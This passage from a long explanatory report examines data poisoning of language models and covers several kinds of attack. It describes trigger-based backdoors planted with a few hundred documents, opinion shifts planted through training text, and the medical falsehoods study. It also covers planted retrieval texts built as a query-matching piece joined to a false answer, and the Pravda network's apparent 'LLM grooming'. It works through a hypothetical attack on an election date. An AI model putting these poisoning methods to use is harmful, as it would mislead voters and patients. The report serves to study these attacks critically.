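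Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning, so their results don't establish that the web's large supply of clean text makes pretraining attacks stronger. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German output disappeared. Adding more clean lists began to weaken the backdoor once poison was so rare that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. In pretraining with 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens, nearly every batch contains none.

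### Damage that does depend on the share

Poison can also make a model worse at everything, with no trigger involved, and here the rate does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupt. They then measured how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was on clean text. Souly and colleagues had used perplexity to detect gibberish after a trigger, whereas this is a measure of general quality. The relative increase approximately followed a power law,

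increase ≈ K × r^s

where r is the poison rate and K and s are constants fitted to the results. If s were 1, doubling the clean text around a fixed set of poisoned documents would roughly halve the damage. If s were 2, it would cut the damage to a quarter.

The fitted exponent s was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss near its optimum would normally give exactly 2, and they attribute the difference to rare but informative examples, which models learn late. They used higher poison rates than backdoor research does, and their theory gives a reason to expect a different exponent at very low rates, so the formula can't be relied on at a rate of 0.00016%.

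A few hundred poisoned documents can install a backdoor because hardly any clean document bears on what should follow a made-up tag. Degrading a model's general quality is harder, because every clean document helps the model predict ordinary language and so counteracts corrupt text that makes those predictions worse. The same 250 documents can therefore install a working backdoor without visibly reducing general quality. When Souly and colleagues put a backdoored version of Pythia through standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, its scores barely differed from the original's. A developer who checks only for a drop in such scores would miss the attack.

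### Can 250 documents corrupt any AI?

When Anthropic announced the research, it wrote that it did not know whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It did not claim that 250 documents can corrupt any AI model, though the result is popularly described that way.

The 250 documents taught a model to produce random text after a tag, which is about as simple as a backdoor can be. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complicated way of stealing data. Hu and colleagues have since tested something closer to that, and their results support the caution. In one test, the trigger was a rare string of characters in material the agent was reading, and the backdoor was a command to download and run the attacker's program. With 2,500 poisoned documents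 in 100 billion tokens, the finished model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of requests.

Those documents averaged about 200 tokens, so together they contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in models up to three times the size. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8%, and with 500,000 it was 20%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably noise. The large gap between 50,000 and 500,000 documents is less likely to be noise, and it shows that a few hundred or even a few thousand documents are not enough for every backdoor. Because the amount of clean text stayed essentially the same, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data rose together, so these results don't show that the share determines whether this backdoor works.

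The size of the models is another limit. The largest had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion, about 23 times as many. Hu and colleagues tested models only up to 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents required stayed flat while the training text grew more than twentyfold, so it would be rash for a developer to assume that it starts rising just beyond the largest model tested. But this result cannot establish what happens at 15 trillion tokens, particularly since developers now train many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues went only as far as 40, and only in their two smaller model sizes.

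How later training affects a backdoor is the least settled question. The 72 models went through pretraining only, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and for Pythia the training reduced it almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the examples taught the opposite of the backdoor, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples to counter it.

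In other experiments, however, backdoors survived post-training. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of post-training when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. Hu and colleagues put their models through the same three stages of post-training as Olmo 3, using only clean data, and the file-path backdoor persisted almost unchanged. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

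The wording of the poison strongly affected whether it lasted. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. The final success rate for the file path was 3.2% with the imitated conversations and 92.7% with the prose. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of responding more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. Both versions used 0.1% of the training text, far more than 250 documents, so the result is weak evidence about whether the original gibberish backdoor would have survived.

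To mislead voters with a backdoor, an attacker needs the trigger to appear in their conversations with the model, a problem none of these experiments had to solve. A voter who asks when Harlow County votes won't type "blue heron ballot". Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using file paths that would occur naturally on the target's computer as triggers. In an election, the attacker could use the county's name. But clean pages also contain that name next to the right date, so the attacker would lose the advantage that made 250 documents enough.

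## Shifting what a model says without a trigger

An opinion shift suits an attack on an election better than a backdoor does, because it can reach every voter who asks. But it is also easier to detect, since an employee of the county election office could discover a wrong date just by asking the chatbot when Harlow County votes.

An opinion shift is also harder to produce, because the planted claim competes with honest text, and the amount of honest text tends to grow with the training set. If a share c of N clean documents give the right date, the fraction P / (P + C) from the discussion of backdoors becomes

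P / (P + cN)

The formula predicts that an opinion shift depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so if the developer doubles the training set, the attacker has to plant twice as much to keep the same odds of success. A backdoor, however, depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

It also predicts that obscure subjects are the easiest targets, as they are in search. Perhaps no page mentions a particular candidate for county clerk, so the training data would contain hardly anything to contradict a rumour about her.

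Real models don't learn by counting pages, and many have already learned something about the subject. Developers increasingly continue pretraining existing models on new text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) points out that it was unclear whether repeated falsehoods in that text could overwrite facts a model had already learned. All the experiments described here involve text that reaches a model through training.

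### A hundred false comparisons

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first test of opinion shift in pretraining. The team, which was not the one behind *Anti-AI in the Wild*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text.

The poison for this test covered a hundred comparisons. Fifty were between rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, with the favourite chosen at random. The other fifty were about facts, and the poison always gave the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, the researchers had a language model write 50 questions with answers. They put 40 of these into the training data as short conversations and kept ten for testing.

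They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They counted the attack as successful if a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer. The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas was bigger than California, the largest model replied that Texas was slightly smaller and invented an area for each state.

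The 0.1% apparently covered all hundred comparisons together. If they shared it equally, each false claim had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training text. The paper also reports that poisoning can survive post-training at a total rate of 0.001%, but that result comes from a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues chose that attack for the tests at lower rates because it was their most potent, and they did not test attempts to shift the model's opinions below 0.1%.

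They argue that a real attacker could reach 0.1%. They estimate that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the open model they were imitating, and that an attacker could corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia, or nearly 0.3% of the training data. But the attacker would have to make a well-timed bad edit to practically every article. Newer training sets also rely less on Wikipedia. It accounts for only 0.067% of documents in the collection behind Olmo 3, according to Graf and colleagues, so even an attacker who controlled all of Wikipedia would fall short of 0.1% of documents.

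Reaching 0.1% of 5.9 trillion tokens with a single false date would take nearly 300 million copies of the Harlow sentence, but the attacker's campaign would leave only about 130 copies.

### Medical falsehoods at 0.001%

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a much lower rate in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), on a subject where wrong answers can injure people. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set, by adding false, AI-written medical articles. One invented study concerned the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place. The team also showed how an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's code, where a crawler might collect them but readers would not see them.

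Corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this amounted to one million tokens out of 100 billion, which took about 2,000 articles and led to 4.8% more harmful content. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers were wrong at this level of corruption. The 4.8% increase is more useful than the 7% error rate because unpoisoned models also make medical errors.

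This is stronger evidence for opinion shift than the comparisons of printers, since the web contains a lot of sound medical text that competes with the false articles. However, the researchers measured harmful content in general, which doesn't show how often a model would repeat a particular false statement, such as a wrong date that an attacker wants to appear in an answer.

TechSpot reports the team's estimate that an attack on Llama 2 70B, a much larger model from Meta, would take 40,000 articles. That is twenty times as many as in the experiment, and Meta trained Llama 2 on about twenty times as much text. In this estimate, the number of poisoned articles grows in proportion to the training data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number needed for a backdoor stays roughly constant. The team did not train a model of that size to check the estimate.

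Standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. A good score on a fixed set of exam questions is evidently weak evidence of a model's accuracy on subjects those questions leave out, and the date of a county election is unlikely to be on any benchmark.

### Brand preferences in small models

Graf and colleagues tested opinion shift at several poisoning rates and model sizes. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each of three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. The answers always favoured the first company in the pair, for varied reasons such as cost or safety. Forty of each 60 went into the training data, and the other 20 were used as the test. The score was the percentage of test questions on which the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the first company than to the same answer with the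 names swapped.

The researchers trained a separate model for each pair of rivals, rate and model size, on about 40 tokens of text per parameter. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the largest model therefore had

1.3 billion × 40 × 0.00001 = 520,000 poisoned tokens

while the smallest, with 65 million parameters, had only 26,000. The table gives the shift in percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs.

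| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens at 0.001% | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 60,000 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

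Before post-training, the same poisoning rate had a larger effect on larger models. Those models also received up to twenty times as much poison, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of poison. Nobody has yet shown that a constant number of documents can shift a model's opinion regardless of the model's size.

Other results from the same experiment do hint that the amount of poison matters more than the formula at the start suggests. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model received about 260,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 284,000 that the 709-million-parameter model received at 0.001%. The larger model had eleven times as much clean text to dilute the poison, yet the shifts in their answers were similar, at 11.1 points for the larger model and 9.5 for the smaller. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 17.6 and 18.6 points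 respectively.

Perhaps larger models learn enough from each example to make up for the extra clean text, as researchers have suggested for backdoors. The clean text may also have contained little that contradicted the poison. Few web pages say whether Citroen or Renault has better roadside assistance, whereas many would give the date of an election. The results no longer matched after post-training, when the smallest model kept shifts of 5.5 and 7.4 points from those two amounts of poison and the larger one kept only 1.5 and 2.7.

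### How little survives post-training

For the largest model, post-training on clean conversations cut the shift at the lowest poisoning rate from 11.2 points to 2.3. The test had only 60 questions across the three pairs, so reversing the result on one question would move the average by about 1.7 points. That makes a shift of 2.3 points hard to tell from no shift. With a hundred times as much poison, the shift after post-training was only slightly larger, at 2.6 points.

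The format of the poison may also matter. The figures in the table come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also removed the speaker labels, so that the planted text looked more like an ordinary comment. At a rate of 0.1%, this text still shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training. After post-training the shift was −0.3 points, which is no visible effect.

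Hu and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors, where ordinary prose survived post-training far better than imitated conversations. The two results are hard to compare because their prose stated a rule as a fact, while the comments without labels were still questions followed by answers. An attacker might do better with flat statements such as the Harlow sentence, but the brand experiment didn't include any.

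The small shift after post-training also seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which false comparisons survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their models had more poison for each comparison than the largest model had at 0.001%, though only slightly more if the poison was split equally among the hundred comparisons. The teams also used different conversations for post-training, and either set may have erased more of the planted preferences. Neither team varied the amount of post-training, so it remains unknown how much an opinion shift can survive.

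Even before post-training, the planted preference was far from reliable. The highest average score for any model and poisoning rate was 73.9%, compared with about 55% for an unpoisoned model of that size. Even with one token in every thousand poisoned, the models favoured the other company on more than a quarter of the test questions. The test also allowed only two answers, whereas a real chatbot might decline to choose or list the strengths of both companies.

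Opinion text helps the attacker because it often survives rewriting. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, the planted opinion survived in 65.3% of them, while the random characters of a gibberish backdoor survived in 1.2%. A rewriting model removes gibberish because it looks like an error, but a fluent sentence in favour of Boeing does not look like one.

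The planted questions and answers averaged about 37 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments. If each comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set, the attacker would have to try about 8 million pages. For a model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, keeping the rate of poisoned tokens at 0.001% would take more than a million surviving comments and about 900 million attempts. Those figures assume that the effect depends on this rate. If it depends more on the total amount of poison, the number of attempts needed for a large model would be much closer to 8 million, and some of the effect would still have to survive post-training.

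### Chinese state media in commercial models

The models in these experiments were small, and the public never used them. The strongest evidence from widely used chatbots comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in Nature. The studies examine whether governments that control the press also influence AI models through the text the models learn from.

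Five of the studies concern China, where the researchers could trace text to the state. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government-written scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They call these articles state-coordinated media. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long sequences of words with the articles.

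About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, around 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the state's wording had reached the training set through other sites that reused it.

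Companies don't disclose what their commercial models train on, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the same material. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced something very close to the rest. Several versions of GPT and Claude did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The state phrases were, if anything, less predictable than the others, so the models probably weren't just guessing the ends of stock phrases they hadn't read. The most likely explanation is that state-coordinated text was in the training data of all these models.

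### What 6,400 articles did to Llama 2

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on state-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics from the same period, and a third on randomly chosen Chinese web pages with no close match to state-coordinated media. All the versions then had the same post-training in English.

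The researchers asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were judged more favourable in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The effect also appeared in other languages, and was strongest in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

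The change could be large enough to reverse an answer. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country. A version trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still called it an autocracy.

Training on any of the three collections made the answers more favourable, so part of the change came from the additional Chinese text itself. Scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with unscripted news about similar events. Because the researchers controlled the text used to train each version, the results are causal evidence that state-written text can change a model's political answers.

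The 6,400 articles can't be compared directly with the 250 documents that installed a backdoor, because those 250 were scattered through billions of tokens of clean text, while every document in this experiment's additional training was state-scripted. The model was also trained on the articles after everything else in pretraining, and models tend to retain recent text better. Its earlier training included little Chinese text to offset them. The researchers updated only a limited set of added weights to save computing power, a method called LoRA, and they say they don't know how closely any of this resembles commercial training. They first saved a copy of the model after 6,400 articles, so a smaller number might have worked. Nobody tested how many articles it would take if they were mixed into ordinary training data.

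### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues could not change the training data of commercial models, so they varied the language of their questions instead. Models draw more heavily on Chinese text when they answer in Chinese. If Chinese state media has influenced them, the same question about China should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers that researchers had translated into the same language, so the assistants didn't know which language each was originally in. In a preregistered test, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

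When a language model judged the answers, the gap appeared in all four models tested and was wider in the more capable ones. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The same pattern appeared with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, so it isn't just a product of the questions the researchers wrote.

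The last study looked beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that text in the language comes largely from one country. The researchers asked four commercial models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English in the comparison.

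### Cause, amount and intent

Only the Llama experiment changed a model's training data and measured the result. The comparisons of languages and countries are correlational and have other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may on average be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even when nobody scripts what they write. Censorship may also have removed critical pages before a crawler could save them, which would be state influence but not planted text. Companies may post-train their models differently in different languages.

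Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all of them together. That seems right for China, where they have the text in a training set, the memorised phrases, a demonstrated mechanism and the expected slant. For the 37 countries, they have only the correlation. The studies don't show how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state media in either case, because there is no version of GPT-4o trained without state media for comparison.

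None of this shows that a small amount of text is enough to change what a model says. The Chinese state has published this material in enormous quantities for years, and at least 3.1 million documents in a single training set echo it, far more than the few hundred comments an attacker might post.

The studies also do not show that anyone meant to influence AI. The government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and the researchers believe the effect on models has so far been unintentional. The effect is therefore not data poisoning, although they worry that governments will now see a reason to attempt it. The slant is different from a false claim about an election. An overly kind description of a ruling party could matter in a campaign, but the researchers did not test whether state media can make a model give voters a wrong date or repeat an invented scandal.

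### State media in other languages

A government's share of the text in a language depends partly on how much everyone else publishes. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured this share by searching FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for pages from state media websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, using a broad definition of state media that includes publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC.

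State media made up 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, the highest share of any language. The share was 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, languages that have far more other text. In English it never exceeded about 0.6% of a crawl. A high share doesn't always mean propaganda, since all of the 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, came from independent broadcasters.

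The Uyghur figure of 17.8% also needs care. It represents fewer than 30,000 pages, because FineWeb-2 has only about 166,000 in the language. Of those, 58.5% came from outlets that the researchers class as state-controlled, and the rest came from unlabeled outlets. Some of the state-controlled outlets may not be Chinese, because the database behind the labels has since 2025 put the US Agency for Global Media in the same class. The agency's outlets include Radio Free Asia, which long published in Uyghur.

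The Uyghur collection is so small that about 1,700 poisoned pages would make up 1% of it, compared with more than 6 million for the Chinese collection. If opinion shift depends on the share of poisoned pages, speakers of languages with little training text are much easier to target. Li and colleagues did not test this. They measured how much state media the training sets contain, and studied effects on answers only through retrieval.

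Li and colleagues' count for Chinese is also much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, probably mainly because Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own sites, while Waight and colleagues also caught the same wording elsewhere. Only 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches came from known government or news sites. That is about 0.2% when taken as a share of the 1.64%, which is close to Li and colleagues' count. The agreement is partly luck, since the training sets and the lists of sites differ. Still, it suggests that in other languages too, state-written text may be several times more common than a count of official websites indicates.

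The balance can also change without any government publishing more. In English crawls, state-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Part of the rise came around 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets increased. But the jump since late 2024 came mostly because the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell to a fraction of its earlier level. Li and colleagues think the likely cause is publishers blocking crawlers. A broadcaster that blocks crawlers keeps its work out of AI training, but this also removes some of the honest text that could counter a planted claim.

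## Planting text for chatbots to find by search

A planted page can change a chatbot's answers within days if the chatbot finds it by search. The page also competes with much less text than it would in training, because the model reads only a handful of pages before it answers.

### From question to answer

If a voter asks a chatbot, "Has Harlow County moved its election because of the floods?", the chatbot might search for "Harlow County election flood date change". A search engine compares the query with an index of pages it has already crawled and returns a ranked list. The chatbot takes passages from a few pages near the top, and the model bases its answer and links on them.

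A page that ranks too low never reaches the model, so the ranking matters as much as anything the page claims. In a simple system it depends only on similarity of meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns the question Q and every stored text T into vectors, long lists of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The system then computes

score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

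where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim measures how close the two vectors are. The k texts with the highest scores go to the model. Nothing in the formula rewards a text for being true. Commercial search engines also consider other signals, such as how many sites link to a page, but they don't publish their full methods.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted text has to do in such a system. It must score well enough to be among the k texts, and once there it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These aims can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question would get an excellent score but tell the model nothing. The researchers therefore joined two pieces,

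P = S ⊕ I

where S attracts the search and I carries the false answer. For Harlow County, S could simply be the voter's question, and I could be the sentence about Thursday, November 5. The result would look like an entry on a page of frequently asked questions.

PoisonedRAG tested its attack on a standard set of questions with a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts. With five planted texts per question, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attacker could not see the collection or query the model or the retriever. Five earlier methods all stayed below 70%. The attack did not change the model's weights, so despite its name it isn't data poisoning.

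Five planted texts can be enough in a collection of 2.7 million because the size of the collection hardly matters. If the system passes five texts to the model, the planted texts can take all five places. Later attacks used fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question, and its attack still outperformed existing ones. Chang, Li and colleagues also succeeded with a single document in *One Shot Dominance*.

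These experiments made the attacker's job easier than it is on the open web. The researchers put their texts straight into the collection, whereas a real attacker's new website may never rank near the top of search results. Standard test questions also tend to have few correct texts competing with the planted ones. When *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) added more correct texts that closely matched the questions, the attacks became much less effective.

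### When one page is enough

Whether a voter runs into a data void can depend on how they word their question. A voter who searches for the date of the midterms finds thousands of correct pages, but one who also mentions flood repairs may see the attacker's page first.

The only page on flood repairs has no competition in searches on that subject, even if a billion pages cover other subjects. Similarly, unrelated clean text in a training set doesn't counteract a backdoor's trigger. But a void is much easier to close than a backdoor is to remove. The county clerk can publish a page headed "No, the election has not moved", and it will start to compete as soon as the search engine indexes it.

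Chatbots can be more easily misled by a false story that has had little coverage, as a case from Armenia shows. In March 2026, fake videos showed two foreign rock singers criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) later asked four chatbots whether internationally known artists had criticised him, and 11 of 24 answers said yes. Neutral questions about six better-covered false stories produced only one wrong answer in total. Some of the yes answers named artists who weren't in the videos, so the chatbots may have been guessing as well as repeating what they had found.

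### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known large source of text that chatbots might find this way. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign online interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Viginum attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation with CheckFirst, reported technical evidence from the websites that also pointed to Tigerweb. The European Union sanctioned the company and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in 2025, but the sites were still publishing in March 2026.

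The Pravda sites publish only copied material. Software takes articles from Russian state media and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, then translates them for each site. Viginum's first report on the sites covered only five, all aimed at Europe. Within weeks of that report, EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, found that the campaign had expanded significantly in the EU.

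A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 distinct sites at 182 web addresses. The sites included one for Guinea-Bissau, one in Basque and one about President Macron. Other counts range from about 150 to more than 190 sites, partly because many addresses redirect to one another and partly because some researchers include the operators' older sites aimed at Russia and Ukraine.

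### Millions of articles, few readers

Reports often say that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The figure comes from the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, which did not count a year's articles. It counted what ten of the 97 sites published in 48 hours in January or early February 2025 and scaled up:

213.4 articles per site × 97 sites × 182.5 periods of 48 hours ≈ 3.8 million a year

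Its own total is slightly lower, at "more than 3.6 million". More than half of the sampled articles came from one Serbian-language site, without which the same method would give about 2 million. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The American Sunlight Project therefore considers its figure an underestimate. The figure is an annual rate for early 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2024.

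DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counts just over 3.7 million articles over the network's whole history, from the summer of 2023 into 2025, so the network is unlikely to have published 3.6 million in 2024 alone. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put the 2024 output at roughly 6,000 articles a day, as Pulse Z reports, which comes to about 2.2 million for the year. The institute also found that output peaked at 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, a rate that would produce 8.4 million a year if sustained.

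Hardly anyone seems to read the sites. The one for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, though it was fairly new. The American Sunlight Project found 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites, and half had eight subscribers or fewer. The network's 12 working accounts on X had about 24 followers each, and they all followed one another.

### Who the articles are for

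The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites' intended readers are machines, and coined the term "LLM grooming" for the technique. The sites have no search function, their pictures overlap the text, and scrolling often fails. A Chinese article called the BRICS countries "BRIKS", an error that comes from machine-translating Russian. RT's site shows that Russian propagandists can build attractive sites when they want human readers, so the group concluded that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models, though later accounts often state this as fact.

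The inference is reasonable but not strong. Cheap automated sites tend to look like this whoever they are for. The sites' search optimisation, which the American Sunlight Project also cites, attracts people as well as crawlers. The group itself offers two other motives: filling the web with pro-Russian material so that people and other publishers come across it, and making claims seem true by repeating them in many places. DFRLab says the sites can also be used to carry the work of sanctioned Russian outlets to audiences those outlets can no longer reach directly.

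The network's dates also don't show whether it was built to target chatbots. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT. But the wider network had been running pro-Kremlin news aggregators since 2014, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, so its operators were copying news in bulk long before they could have been doing it to influence chatbots. In April 2024, they launched a large batch of new domains ahead of the European Parliament elections in June. That was probably too late to get into the training data of any chatbot that voters would use, so if the elections were the target, the articles had to reach voters directly or through search.

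DFRLab nevertheless concluded in its 2026 audit that the network is "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of some language models. The design of the sites doesn't justify that much confidence, although the operators may well have adopted the aim later, after the press described it.

Other propagandists have stated the aim openly. John Mark Dougan, an American who lives in Moscow and produces pro-Russian disinformation, told a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI", according to The Decoder. He was plainly talking about training, but he isn't known to run the Pravda network, so his remark is better evidence of what Russian propagandists in general want than of what Tigerweb wants.

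### A plan to "train" six AI platforms

The most detailed written evidence of intent comes from leaked files of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow PR firm that works for the Kremlin and is under American, British and EU sanctions. The news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained the files and shared them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a group of investigative journalists. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, describe a file called "Projects 2026", which includes a "self-filling knowledge base" aimed at Germany that already has more than 200,000 pages in its database.

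Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, report that the firm planned to copy Wikipedia. For an Armenian version, editors would find the most-read pages and insert Russian narratives into them. An English translation of the file, *Projects 2026* on Khodorkovsky's blog, gives the same monthly targets for Germany and Armenia. Staff would edit 100 articles, carry out 200 search promotions using "behavioral factors" (presumably faked clicks and visits), and do 500 rounds of "training" on 6 AI platforms with the edited articles.

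The plan is clearly aimed at chatbots, but the file doesn't define "training", and an outsider can't order OpenAI or Google to train a model on an article. The staff may have planned to get the pages into crawlers' archives, or to paste them into conversations in the hope that companies would train on those conversations. They may also have meant asking chatbots questions that would lead the chatbots to search for the pages, which wouldn't change any model.

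The files are probably genuine. European officials and researchers told Baker and Bengani that they believed so, and the reporters used domain records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. But the file lists targets and the firm's own claims of progress, and the firm had reasons to impress its client. Hovhannisyan and colleagues say the strategy involves tens of thousands of clone websites, whereas the translated file lists only two knowledge bases, with about 250,000 pages in total.

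There is little sign that the plan worked. Baker and Bengani found three sites with copied Wikipedia pages about Armenia, all registered in January 2026. The sites' internet provider suspended them on June 9, two days after an election that Pashinyan won decisively. A lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last, because their owners can't keep them up to date. Neither investigation identified a chatbot answer that came from one of the sites.

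The Pravda network has more clearly succeeded, at least through search. When DFRLab and CheckFirst tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini in early 2025, the chatbots displayed material from its sites, and none showed a warning about the source. Estimates of how often this happens in ordinary use range from rarely to about a third of answers.

### Wikipedia, Community Notes and the press

A chatbot can also pick up the network's claims from other sites. If a Wikipedia editor bases a sentence on a Pravda article, a chatbot that retrieves the Wikipedia page may repeat the sentence and cite Wikipedia.

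Not all of the roughly 1,900 Wikipedia links that CheckFirst counted lead to propaganda, though. Most point to crimea-news.com, which is much older than the sites built for Western audiences. Russian Wikipedia often uses the links in biographies and articles on regional politics. Ukrainian Wikipedia has 580, many in articles about the war, including accounts of Russian losses. DFRLab sees signs of coordination in these patterns, but its data don't identify who added the links. An editor looking for a source on a local event may have taken the site for an ordinary news outlet.

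DFRLab and CheckFirst found 153 Community Notes, the short corrections that X users attach to misleading posts, that cited the network between late 2023 and early 2025, but most did so to debunk a claim or show its Russian origin. About 25 dealt with a story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood stars, including Angelina Jolie.

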